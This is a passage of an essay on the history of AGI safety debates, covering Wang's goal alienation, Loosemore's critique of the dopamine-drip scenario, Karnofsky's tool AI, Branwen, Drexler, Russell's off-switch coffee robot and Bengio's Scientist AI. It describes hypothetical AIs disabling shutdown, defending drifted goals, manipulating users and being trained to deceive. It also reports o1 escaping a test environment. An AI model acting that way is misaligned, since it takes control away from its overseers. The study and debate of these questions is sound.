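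Wang calls NARS "non-axiomatic" because it treats nothing it has learned as permanently certain. In his course notes, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he objects that other AI systems represent a goal as "certain, static, and complete". NARS has many goals at once, and they can conflict. People give it its *original goals*, and it produces *derived goals* itself. If it has goal A and a belief that B will lead to A, it can derive B as a goal.

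It doesn't start pursuing B immediately. It treats the derivation as evidence that B is desirable, and its other goals can supply more evidence for or against. In one version of NARS, *f* is the share of the evidence that favours B, and *c*, a number between 0 and 1, represents how much evidence there is. The overall desirability of B is then:

$$d = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

With no evidence at all, *d* is 0.5. NARS pursues B only when *d* passes a threshold.

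Suppose a library gives a robot of this kind the goal of getting visitors the books they want. The robot learns that people find books more easily on tidy shelves, so it derives the goal of keeping the shelves tidy. Each time someone can't find a misplaced book, the robot derives this goal again and the evidence for it grows. Then the robot notices that visitors make the shelves untidy. Locking the doors would help keep the shelves tidy, but it would also stop visitors from getting any books. If the threshold is 0.8, whether the robot locks the doors depends on which goals it considers.

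| Goals the robot considers | *f* | *c* | *d* | Does it lock the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping visitors and tidy shelves, equally weighted | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Tidy shelves only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |

After a quiet summer, the robot might consider only the shelves. Because its resources are limited, NARS constantly removes low-priority goals from memory, and it can't keep a complete record of why it adopted the ones that remain. If helping visitors has lost its priority, the robot will, without any malfunction, lock them out to serve a goal it adopted to help them.

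Wang calls this *goal alienation*. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he traces the idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described how a motive can become independent of the need it once served. People now play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purpose these activities originally served. Wang thinks most of the motives that distinguish people from other animals arose this way. A designer could allow only derived goals that provably fit the original ones, but Wang says this would produce a conventional computer. He says that to ban goal alienation is "to ban intelligence all together".

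Wang doesn't conclude that AI will get out of control. Every alienated goal comes from an earlier goal and a belief, and beliefs come from experience, so people can influence what a system wants by controlling what it experiences.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser asked Wang whether people should speed up safety research and slow down capability research. Wang agreed that safety was important but rejected the recommendation because he thought it relied on speculation about a kind of AGI that nobody would ever build. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would also want vigorous research on making bird flu deadlier, on the grounds that more research always brings more safety. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking AGI researchers to slow down.

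Wang also objected to the institute's plan to give an AI the right goals at the start. He doubted that its later goals would follow from them, and he wondered who would specify the initial goals, since people agree on almost nothing. He pointed out that a system with perfectly good goals could still do damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation. He argued that mathematical proof couldn't prevent this, because whether an action is safe is an empirical question.

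He therefore expected safety to come mainly from education. He thought designing a "safe AI" was impossible for the same reason that nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. In his view, a useful theory of AGI education would require a good understanding of how the AGI works. He thought people who didn't know how to build an AGI had "no chance" of knowing how to make it safe, and that most of the necessary knowledge would come from "baby AGIs".

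Wang also called the intelligence that comes from a system's design "morally neutral". In his view, designers can implant any goals at the start, and systems with the same design and starting goals can develop very different goals through different experiences. Wang thus accepted much of the logical separation between capability and goals, since nothing in this view suggests that a more intelligent machine will be kinder. He still rejected a separate research programme, because he thought experience would shape a machine's goals too much and nobody could work out the right education without a machine to educate.

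### Does Muehlhauser's definition cover Wang's machines?

Muehlhauser answered that his definition was broader than Wang's and covered everything Wang's did. Under Muehlhauser's optimization definition, a machine built on Wang's principles would count as AGI if it could achieve its goals as well as people can in virtually every domain. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang thought nobody would ever build such a machine, and Wang didn't answer directly.

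Muehlhauser was right that a machine of Wang's kind could be just as powerful and so needed the same attention. But a definition that covers two kinds of machine doesn't show that they behave alike. Wang made a similar objection when he said that a very broad notion of AGI might not support any interesting conclusions. Muehlhauser needed an argument about how all machines under the definition would behave, and he pointed to Bostrom's paper on instrumental goals, which Wang hadn't been able to get.

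Wang discussed Omohundro's version of that argument in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), a paper for that year's AGI conference. He accepted that an AGI would very likely derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, but denied that it would pursue them regardless of the consequences, since it would have other goals too. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if nothing else mattered to them. For both people and machines, he thought the solution was to prevent such a goal from becoming dominant rather than from forming.

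This amounts to conceding much of what Muehlhauser had claimed about machines like Wang's. Goal alienation also makes the proposed solution harder to achieve, because a derived goal can become dominant without anyone intending it, as tidying did in the library.

### Would the machine keep its final goals?

Muehlhauser's other main reply used Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to preserve its final goals. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but not its final ones. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal was to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would.

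Against a system like NARS, this partly assumes what it needs to prove. Muehlhauser treated Wang's derived goals as instrumental goals. But a derived goal is one that the system produced from another goal, and it is instrumental only if the system still pursues it for the sake of another goal. In the library, tidiness was a derived goal that had stopped being instrumental. Bostrom's argument also assumes an agent that can keep track of its final goals and judge possible changes by them. Wang doubts that a real system has enough knowledge and resources to do this reliably. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, reject decision theory and reinforcement learning as models of AGI on similar grounds.

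Part of Bostrom's argument survives, though. If the robot wants visitors to get books, and believes that it will stop helping them once it forgets about them, it can derive the goal of not forgetting. This is an ordinary derivation and doesn't require a single final goal. People with many conflicting motives do something similar when they take a vow or avoid a drug that might change what they care about. Whether the new goal has much effect would depend on the robot's other goals and on whether it thought of the danger in time.

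Wang has shown that a system's goals *can* drift, but not that they must keep drifting once the system has learned to protect them. Muehlhauser's argument does not guarantee that the system would protect the goals its designers chose. Its goals might drift first, and it might then defend the new ones. In the library example, this would mean a robot that locked the doors and resisted anyone who tried to make it care about visitors again.

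Muehlhauser also disputed Wang's claim that safety research had to wait. Most of the open problems Muehlhauser had listed didn't require knowing how to build an AGI. For example, philosophers and computer scientists could already study what people want. Wang's claim is convincing for education, since teachers need a pupil, but less convincing for the problem of what people want, which his own remark about human disagreement helps to describe. He ended the dialogue the next day, saying that both sides had made their beliefs clear.

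### Education as a route to safety

One reader of the dialogue accepted the comparison with children and found it alarming, arguing that people are terrible at educating children and that an AGI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make humans fairly predictable. The reader added that if safety research couldn't help, that would be a reason to stop funding capability research. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

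Wang and two colleagues in Reykjavik, Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, defended the approach in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). They argued that the first AGI would start with no experience and only the resources people gave it. At that stage it couldn't charm its keepers into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was. The keepers could watch for signs that it was gathering resources, radically improving itself or learning about warfare, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. They could also teach it peaceful ways to achieve its goals, because an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. Even an AI that wanted to destroy humanity might hesitate, because it could fail and couldn't rule out that a stronger AI was waiting to act.

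Bieger and colleagues acknowledge that a system could suddenly gain vast knowledge by learning to read or getting internet access. Developers of large language models have since begun with something close to this step, by training the models on enormous amounts of text. In Wang's own theory, goals also keep changing with experience, so a good education doesn't determine what goals a machine will have years later. It is also hard to tell whether the lessons have worked. Clinger, the system that would do anything to stay employed, would behave well for as long as that kept it in its job, even if it hadn't adopted the goals it was taught.

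Wang has kept his definition, and in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a definition influences the path of research and that a good one should be simple, stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary and lead to fruitful work. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, suggested giving slightly more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they judge animals and human experts. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2026 book in Chinese whose title translates as *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*.

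The theory of goals behind NARS is less settled. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) analyses a paradox in how its logic handles goals and proposes an extension. This partly supports Wang's position, because a detailed theory of how to educate such a system would have been premature in 2012. But it also means that researchers are still revising their account of how NARS reasons about its goals after some forty years of work on the system.

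### Loosemore's Maverick Nanny

Loosemore had co-written the chapter "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" with Goertzel, so his optimism about safety didn't depend on slow progress. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked a scenario that the psychologist Gary Marcus had described in the New Yorker, in which people program a machine to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. MIRI had described a similar machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore remarked that most people would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, yet MIRI called the machine superintelligent.

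Loosemore thought such a machine would be incoherent. A superintelligent Nanny would know that its reasoning could go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers tell it that the drip is not what they meant and must be the result of a design error. The scenario works only if the Nanny answers that it doesn't care. It would then treat its conclusion as certain while knowing that its reasoning is fallible. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and found the same doctrine in the literalness of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie.

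In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version he posted in 2015, he added that a machine that ignored such strong evidence about the drip had probably ignored evidence before, so it was hard to see how it could have become superintelligent. If the machine did notice the contradiction, he expected it to redesign itself to remove it.

Loosemore blamed the scenario on the assumption that the Nanny stores its goal as an explicit statement and maximises a number that measures how well the world fits it. With that design, one badly worded statement can lead to disaster. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motivation would work the same way as its thinking, with no single statement of the goal.

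If such a machine were looking after an elderly man, it would take into account his comfort, his dislike of needles, his plans to see his grandchildren, what he said at breakfast and thousands of other things. A dopamine drip might satisfy one or two of these constraints but would violate most of the rest. Loosemore pointed out that nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the swarm kind already existed in about seven billion people. He accused Legg and Hutter of ignoring how human minds work, and of redefining "intelligence" so that a single-minded optimizer would qualify.

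### Understanding and caring

A reader of the longer version replied with an imaginary piece of code. Its programmers try to define benevolence, call their definition B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine may later realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but "it would not care", because its goal is B001.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. The machine would have a reason to change its plan if the programmers showed that the plan would produce less B001 than it expected. But if they show only that they never meant B001, it can believe them completely and carry on. It accepts every fact they present, so it isn't claiming to be infallible. It also has every reason to correct its mistakes about other subjects, such as power stations and human psychology, because it needs accurate beliefs about them to get more B001.

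Loosemore replied that the reader was only repeating the position he had refuted, and that using "benevolence" to mean whatever the code contained assumed the conclusion. Another reader thought Loosemore himself was equivocating between the word's ordinary meaning and its programmed one.

Loosemore's argument is stronger as advice about design. He suggested code that checks the machine's plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine programmed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't have to check with them before rewiring them. It would have to if its programmers had built the check to apply to every plan and take priority over efficiency. An AI built to Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treats its programmers' statements as evidence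 of what they mean, would respond to their complaint about the drip much as Loosemore expected.

A later essay, *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, accepts that part of his case. It treats an AI's own understanding of what people want as a promising target for the AI's goals, but agrees that a machine will not automatically do what people mean.

Swarm relaxation wouldn't make the machine care either. Some of the seven billion people Loosemore counts as examples are cruel, and many of those understand well what their victims want. Spreading a machine's motivation over thousands of weak constraints prevents one badly worded sentence from ruining it, but it also leaves engineers without a single statement of that motivation to read and correct.

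## Tool AI: the proposal for general intelligence without goals

Wang and Loosemore treated motivation as part of intelligence, but Holden Karnofsky asked why an AGI needed any motivation. Most definitions of AGI don't mention goals, so perhaps a machine without goals could meet them.

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that it assumed an AGI would be an agent. Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and admitted that nobody at the institute had answered this objection clearly in writing.

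### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Google Maps was already far better than Karnofsky at planning routes. It scores several possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal of getting the driver anywhere, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its advice.

Karnofsky called a program like this a *tool*. A tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky suspected that intelligence always involves scoring possible actions before taking one. If so, programmers could build the scoring step and leave out the instruction to act. Nearly all existing software could run this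 way, so he thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows an agent to have almost any final goal. Karnofsky went further and described a general intelligence with no final goal, which would be neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. He also noticed that Omohundro's argument about AI drives could not apply to such a system, because the premise he disputed was "embedded in its very definition of AI". Omohundro had defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them. Few people in these debates rejected an argument about risk so directly because of how it defined AI.

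If Karnofsky was right, people could ask a tool AGI how to build a safe agent, inspect its reasoning and test any proposed goal before giving it to a machine that could act. He thought this might make all earlier work on Friendly AI "moot". He also thought the institute's plan was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% for an agent built on its theory, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the theory, because nobody could have tried it out first.

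He also doubted that programmers would work on intelligence and friendliness separately. Programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how much it helped people, so he thought a successful AGI might have friendliness "baked in". But Clinger, the system that did every job well in order to stay employed, would have seemed just as helpful.

Karnofsky answered some obvious objections. He said a tool that needed more data could recommend ways to collect it, and could improve its own software for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Somebody might still build an agent in a race for power, but he thought a programmer that reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness anyway. This last answer assumes careful programmers would not want to build agents.

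### A planner that only displays its plans

Suppose a rural district asks an AI planner how to shorten the average time its ambulances take to reach a patient. The planner predicts the result of each plan and ranks the plans, but it can't send an ambulance anywhere.

| Plan | Average time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let the planner dispatch the ambulances itself | 6 minutes | Nobody reviews its decisions |
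| Stop answering calls from remote farms | 7 minutes | People on those farms get no ambulance |
| Station two ambulances nearer the villages | 9 minutes | Higher rent |
| Change nothing | 11 minutes | None |

A goal enters when somebody decides that the best plan is the one with the lowest average response time. This is a bad criterion, because the district can improve its average by abandoning the patients who live furthest away. An agent with the same criterion might abandon them. With a tool, officials can read the plan, see what is wrong with it and station the ambulances nearer the villages. They can also change the criterion, and the planner has no reason to stop them.

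This protection depends on the officials understanding the plans. A plan for a whole health service might run to thousands of pages, so the planner would have to summarise it, and it would need another criterion for selecting a good summary. If the programmers train the planner to write summaries that officials accept, the summary of the second plan that best meets this criterion may leave out the farms. The planner would then be selecting words for their effect on people, although it still only displays text.

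The plan at the top of the list illustrates a different problem. *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, points out that the AI itself is always an especially useful resource for the people consulting it. The most efficient plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge. The planner can recommend this without wanting power, as long as it correctly predicts that it would dispatch ambulances faster than people do.

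### Yudkowsky's reply

Before 2012, Yudkowsky had written that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague, and Yudkowsky answered him in more detail within three months.

He first pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a general planner could check only a tiny fraction of the possible plans for anything complicated. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. It would need some way to tell promising ideas from useless ones, and its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user had asked for.

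This shows that a planner needs criteria, but a criterion for where to look next is not a final goal. Google Maps, for example, has such a criterion but no final goal.

Yudkowsky was more convincing about the step that Karnofsky had described simply as displaying the result. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could ask for explanations that give the user accurate beliefs, but one of Yudkowsky's readers had found a flaw. In the reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner replies that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the planner's prediction accurate.

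To rule out such answers, programmers would have to specify what the user wants and what counts as an honest explanation. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take largely the same skills as building a safe agent. He allowed that a tool might be the better design, but he wanted specialists in Friendly AI to decide.

He also denied that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the user's approval. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act on their own, because waiting for human approval would slow them down. Leading AI researchers who had thought about the future, including I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, had not seen tools as the obvious answer.

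### Oracles that want to be right

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an *oracle AI*, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design presented "considerable challenges" and examined ways of controlling it.

Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracle AI treated the oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with goals of its own that people had to contain. He thought his proposal was different because a tool AI would have no goals, and so would not need a box.

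The difference matters for the dangers that Bostrom later described in *Superintelligence*. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or try to simplify the world to make it easier to predict. These dangers arise if the oracle's goal is to give correct answers over time. A program that handles each question separately, and whose calculations ignore later questions, has no reason to do either.

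An oracle and a tool could give identical answers for years, and a definition based on those answers would count them as equally intelligent. People would need to know how the designers had built and trained a system before they could tell which kind it was. Even a completely passive system could give good advice to somebody with bad intentions.

### Why customers might prefer agents

In the comments under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, some readers of Karnofsky's post doubted that a tool AGI would remain a tool. One imagined asking a tool for peace on earth. It displays the message "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later the only sound is crickets, apparently because no people are left. Another reader, who already had a robot that cleaned his living room, expected people who could build a tool AGI to want an agent AGI just as much.

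Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, expanded on this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He pointed out that people rarely want advice for its own sake. They ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and they would rather have a car that drives them there.

Waiting for human approval also becomes a greater disadvantage as machines get faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Branwen writes, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

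Branwen thought agents would also be more *intelligent* than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, researchers often need far fewer patients for a medical trial if they can stop once the answer is clear than if the trial's size is fixed. Branwen also gave a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

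The proof assumes that the agent can learn when acting is a bad idea, which is a large part of the safety problem. It also does not show how much better the agent would be. If acting added only a little intelligence, a cautious government would lose little by forbidding it. Branwen expected laws and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but not to remove the pressure to adopt them.

### Drexler's services

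Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, offered a different way to do without a single powerful agent. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described "comprehensive AI services". In his model, people automate AI research one task at a time. One system might collect data, another design a new program and a third test it. Together they could develop a service for almost any task, including developing better services.

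Drexler located general intelligence in the whole collection of services, while most people in the debate had pictured it as a property of one machine. The collection could improve very quickly, which the Singularity Institute had feared, without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing a goal of its own. Individual services would still have limited objectives, such as finishing a translation within an hour. People could also ask several systems for competing plans and use others to criticise them. In the ambulance example, a second system asked only to find patients who would lose out might mention the farms.

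Drexler didn't claim that this made agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated". His model shows that a society could have very advanced AI without handing everything to one agent, but it doesn't show that a society would choose this. A company could connect his services to a single long-term objective, and the combined system would behave much like the agent he wanted to avoid.

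### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Other scientists accepted that AI systems would have goals but saw no reason to expect dangerous ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. He suggested that people may associate intelligence with a desire for power because both evolved in the same species. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Scientific American* in September 2019. They argued that animals that compete for food and mates evolved drives to survive and, in some species, to dominate. AI didn't evolve this way, so it would have such drives only if somebody built them in.

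The argument for tool AI relies on intelligence and goals being logically separate. Bostrom used the same claim to warn that a brilliant machine need not be kind, while Pinker, Zador and LeCun used it to reassure people that such a machine need not be power-hungry. Both inferences are sound, but the two sides disagree about whether machines with ordinary goals would seek power as a means, and a definition of intelligence doesn't answer that question.

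Pinker also used a broader idea of intelligence when it suited his case. He dismissed stories in which a machine causes disaster by following an instruction too literally, because he thought intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what people mean. But if intelligence doesn't supply the goal, understanding what people mean wouldn't make a machine care about it, and the same is true of Loosemore's Nanny.

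Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun in a public discussion on Facebook. He described a robot whose only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance *p* that a person will switch it off before it finishes, but the robot can press a button that disables that person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small *p* is, without any hatred, survival instinct or wish for power.

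LeCun replied that the robot would no longer try to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He thought nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could add new safeguards whenever they saw bad behaviour.

In Russell's example, such a safeguard could be a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is *c*, the robot gains from pressing only when *p* is greater than *c*, so a penalty of 1 or more always works. The designers could set this penalty because they knew about the button. If a more capable robot had a thousand ways to avoid interruption and its designers had penalised 990 of them, it could use one of the other ten. The designers could penalise those later if the robot's first mistake wasn't fatal and it let them change its goal, but Omohundro had argued that it would have a reason not to let them.

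LeCun had therefore moved from claiming that machines would have no motive to seek power to claiming that engineers would remove the motive. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how hard alignment will be, and separating intelligence from goals doesn't support it.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky advocated funding work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a document linked from that post, gives a fuller account.

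Much of Karnofsky's change of mind concerned the experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and found that many had never thought about the problem. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that matching an AI's values to human ones was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools.

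He also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. His tool was supposed to show users its reasoning, but deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, produced systems whose reasoning was extremely hard to inspect. He had known in 2012 that either problem might arise, but had thought it unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, but with "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible".

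By 2016, he no longer expected engineers to build AGI as a planner without goals. Such a planner was still as conceivable as it had been in 2012, so his change of mind didn't require a new definition of intelligence.

Karnofsky later described, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on his blog Cold Takes, how training could produce aims that nobody intended. Suppose people reward an AI whenever they think it has answered well. Sometimes they will be wrong, and will punish a true answer or reward a false one that they like. An AI that learns to say whatever its judges will believe then gets better marks than one that learns to tell the truth. Karnofsky avoided the word "goal" because it sounded too human, and wrote that such a system "aims" at an outcome in the sense that Deep Blue aims at checkmate. In 2012 he had seen "no reason to expect" deception from a program that merely displayed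 its conclusions. Now he thought that people could unintentionally train a question-answering system to deceive them.

He was also very sceptical that the whole world would refrain indefinitely from building dangerous systems. He has since joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he discussed how a leading AI company can reduce the risk by developing cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy.

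### How the predictions turned out

For a short time Karnofsky's default picture looked right. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could discuss almost any subject and mostly answered questions. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) gave him credit for partly foreseeing this, but judged that Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were rushing to turn the new models into agents.

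By late 2026 the leading companies were selling their general-purpose models as agents that write software, browse the web and carry out long tasks. Branwen's economic prediction was right. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise says that companies build agents because customers want them. Karnofsky was right that the same model can either display a plan or carry it out, depending on the software around it. But he had expected mainly reckless people to let a model carry out its plans, and this became an ordinary product. Turning a good planning tool into an agent takes little extra work. As *AI may pursue goals* explains, someone can tell it to keep finding actions that make a goal more likely and to execute them.

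The evidence for Branwen's claim that agents would be more intelligent than tools is more mixed. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without acting in the world, and this took them much further than his argument suggested. Reinforcement learning then made them better at reasoning and at long tasks, as he would have expected. Prediction also blurred his distinction between tools and agents, because a model trained to predict what people write can imitate a person who has goals. Branwen says he took this possibility more seriously after seeing GPT-3 do it.

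Alignment research remained relevant because even chatbots that could only answer questions needed further training to refuse dangerous requests, and that training worked imperfectly. But some of the institute's fears about machines taking instructions too literally look exaggerated for the systems people have built so far. In one of its illustrations, a broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. A commenter on the 2023 discussion observed that a robot running on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron and stop when asked. He added that this doesn't rule out deception or power-seeking by more capable systems.

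As Drexler expected, agents often divide up work and call on specialised programs. But companies built them around a few very general models, whereas he expected general ability to come from combining narrow services.

A real AI model has behaved somewhat like Russell's coffee robot. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. Nobody had given it the goal of escaping, and it left the environment as a means to finishing its task. This is far from wanting to dominate anyone, but Pinker, Zador and LeCun overlook this kind of behaviour in their argument.

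### Scientist AI

Some researchers still want to build AI without goals, though they no longer expect such AI to arise by default. RAND, an American research organization, has modelled the economics of a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which AI can do tasks by itself at least as well as people can. In RAND's model, the Tool World comes from restricting AI, whereas in 2012 Karnofsky thought it would come from ordinary software development.

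The best-known proposal is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which he and his colleagues described in February 2025. That June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Scientist AI would explain the world without trying to change it or to please anyone. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would estimate their uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the system could report that instead of confidently choosing one.

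Bengio's design is meant to address the problem Karnofsky described, in which rewarding an AI for answers people like can teach it to deceive them. Bengio wants to train the system to estimate how probable each answer is, whether or not people like it. Researchers have not yet shown that a system trained this way can match the best agents.

Bengio proposes using Scientist AI to supervise agents, since some people may keep building them. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a limit. Scientist AI needs no goal to do this, but people have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Suppose they allow any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions just under this limit still has about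 a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

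## Stuart Russell and mainstream AI: goals assumed to come from outside

Karnofsky and Bengio hoped for very capable machines with no goals of their own. Most AI researchers of the 1990s and 2000s expected machines to have goals, but assumed people would supply them. These researchers rarely used the term AGI. They worked at universities and large companies on problems such as planning, speech recognition and medical diagnosis, and far outnumbered the people arguing about Friendly AI.

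In 2014 Stuart Russell argued that the field had spent decades making machines better at achieving objectives and had neglected how to choose the right objectives. He later traced this mistake to the field's definition of intelligence, which he had done much to spread as co-author of the standard AI textbook.

### The rational agent

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in late 1994. In the 2017 interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalls that earlier textbooks taught search, game playing and language as unrelated subjects, and that he wanted one idea to connect them. AI researchers had often defined an intelligent system as one that produces a plan guaranteed to reach a goal. But plans in the real world can't be guaranteed to work, and people care about surviving a trip as well as reaching the destination. Russell turned to the economists'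 idea of rationality, which takes into account both how good each outcome would be and how likely it is.

The book's second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it can expect to score best on its *performance measure*, given what it has perceived and what it knows. This measure is the standard of success, and Russell and Norvig wanted it "imposed by some authority" outside the agent. They rejected asking the agent how well it had done, because some agents couldn't answer and others would deceive themselves, like people who fail to get something and then say they never wanted it.

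A designer therefore starts by listing what the agent will perceive, what it can do, what its goals are and where it will work. A medical diagnosis system's goals are a healthy patient and low costs, while an English tutor's goal is the highest possible test score for the student. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, somebody or something other than the agent decides what counts as success. Russell and Norvig add that the goals need not exist anywhere inside the agent, because they only describe how people will judge the design. Even a clock counts as a very simple agent that does the right thing by moving its hands. A student who learned the definition from clocks and English tutors had little reason to imagine a machine that would pursue its goals against opposition.

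Russell and Norvig recognized that the authority setting an agent's performance measure could choose badly. They warned that a clever cleaning robot scored by how much dirt it picks up will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. People really want a clean floor, but that is harder to measure. "You often get what you ask for," they wrote. This is a simple example of the alignment problem, but it appears in a footnote, as advice to people who set performance measures. The chapter itself is about designing agents that do well by whatever measure somebody has set.

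John McCarthy of Stanford, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, also left the choice of goals open. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that an AI might eventually keep making itself more intelligent by thinking about AI, but that no program was good enough to begin. He wrote that most researchers believed human-level AI needed fundamentally new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. When he answered the question of whether some people consider AI a bad idea, he named critics who called it incoherent, impossible or immoral, but none who feared that a machine would pursue the wrong goal.

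The programs of the time help explain this. One of McCarthy's examples was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors or death, so it couldn't plan to deceive a doctor.

### What mainstream researchers said about risk

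In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Neither Russell nor anyone from the Singularity Institute was on the panel.

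AAAI asked the panel when machines might match or surpass human intelligence, whether people could lose control of them, what legal and ethical problems might follow, and what researchers should do in advance. AAAI's description of the study mentioned I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The panel therefore considered much the same danger as the Singularity Institute.

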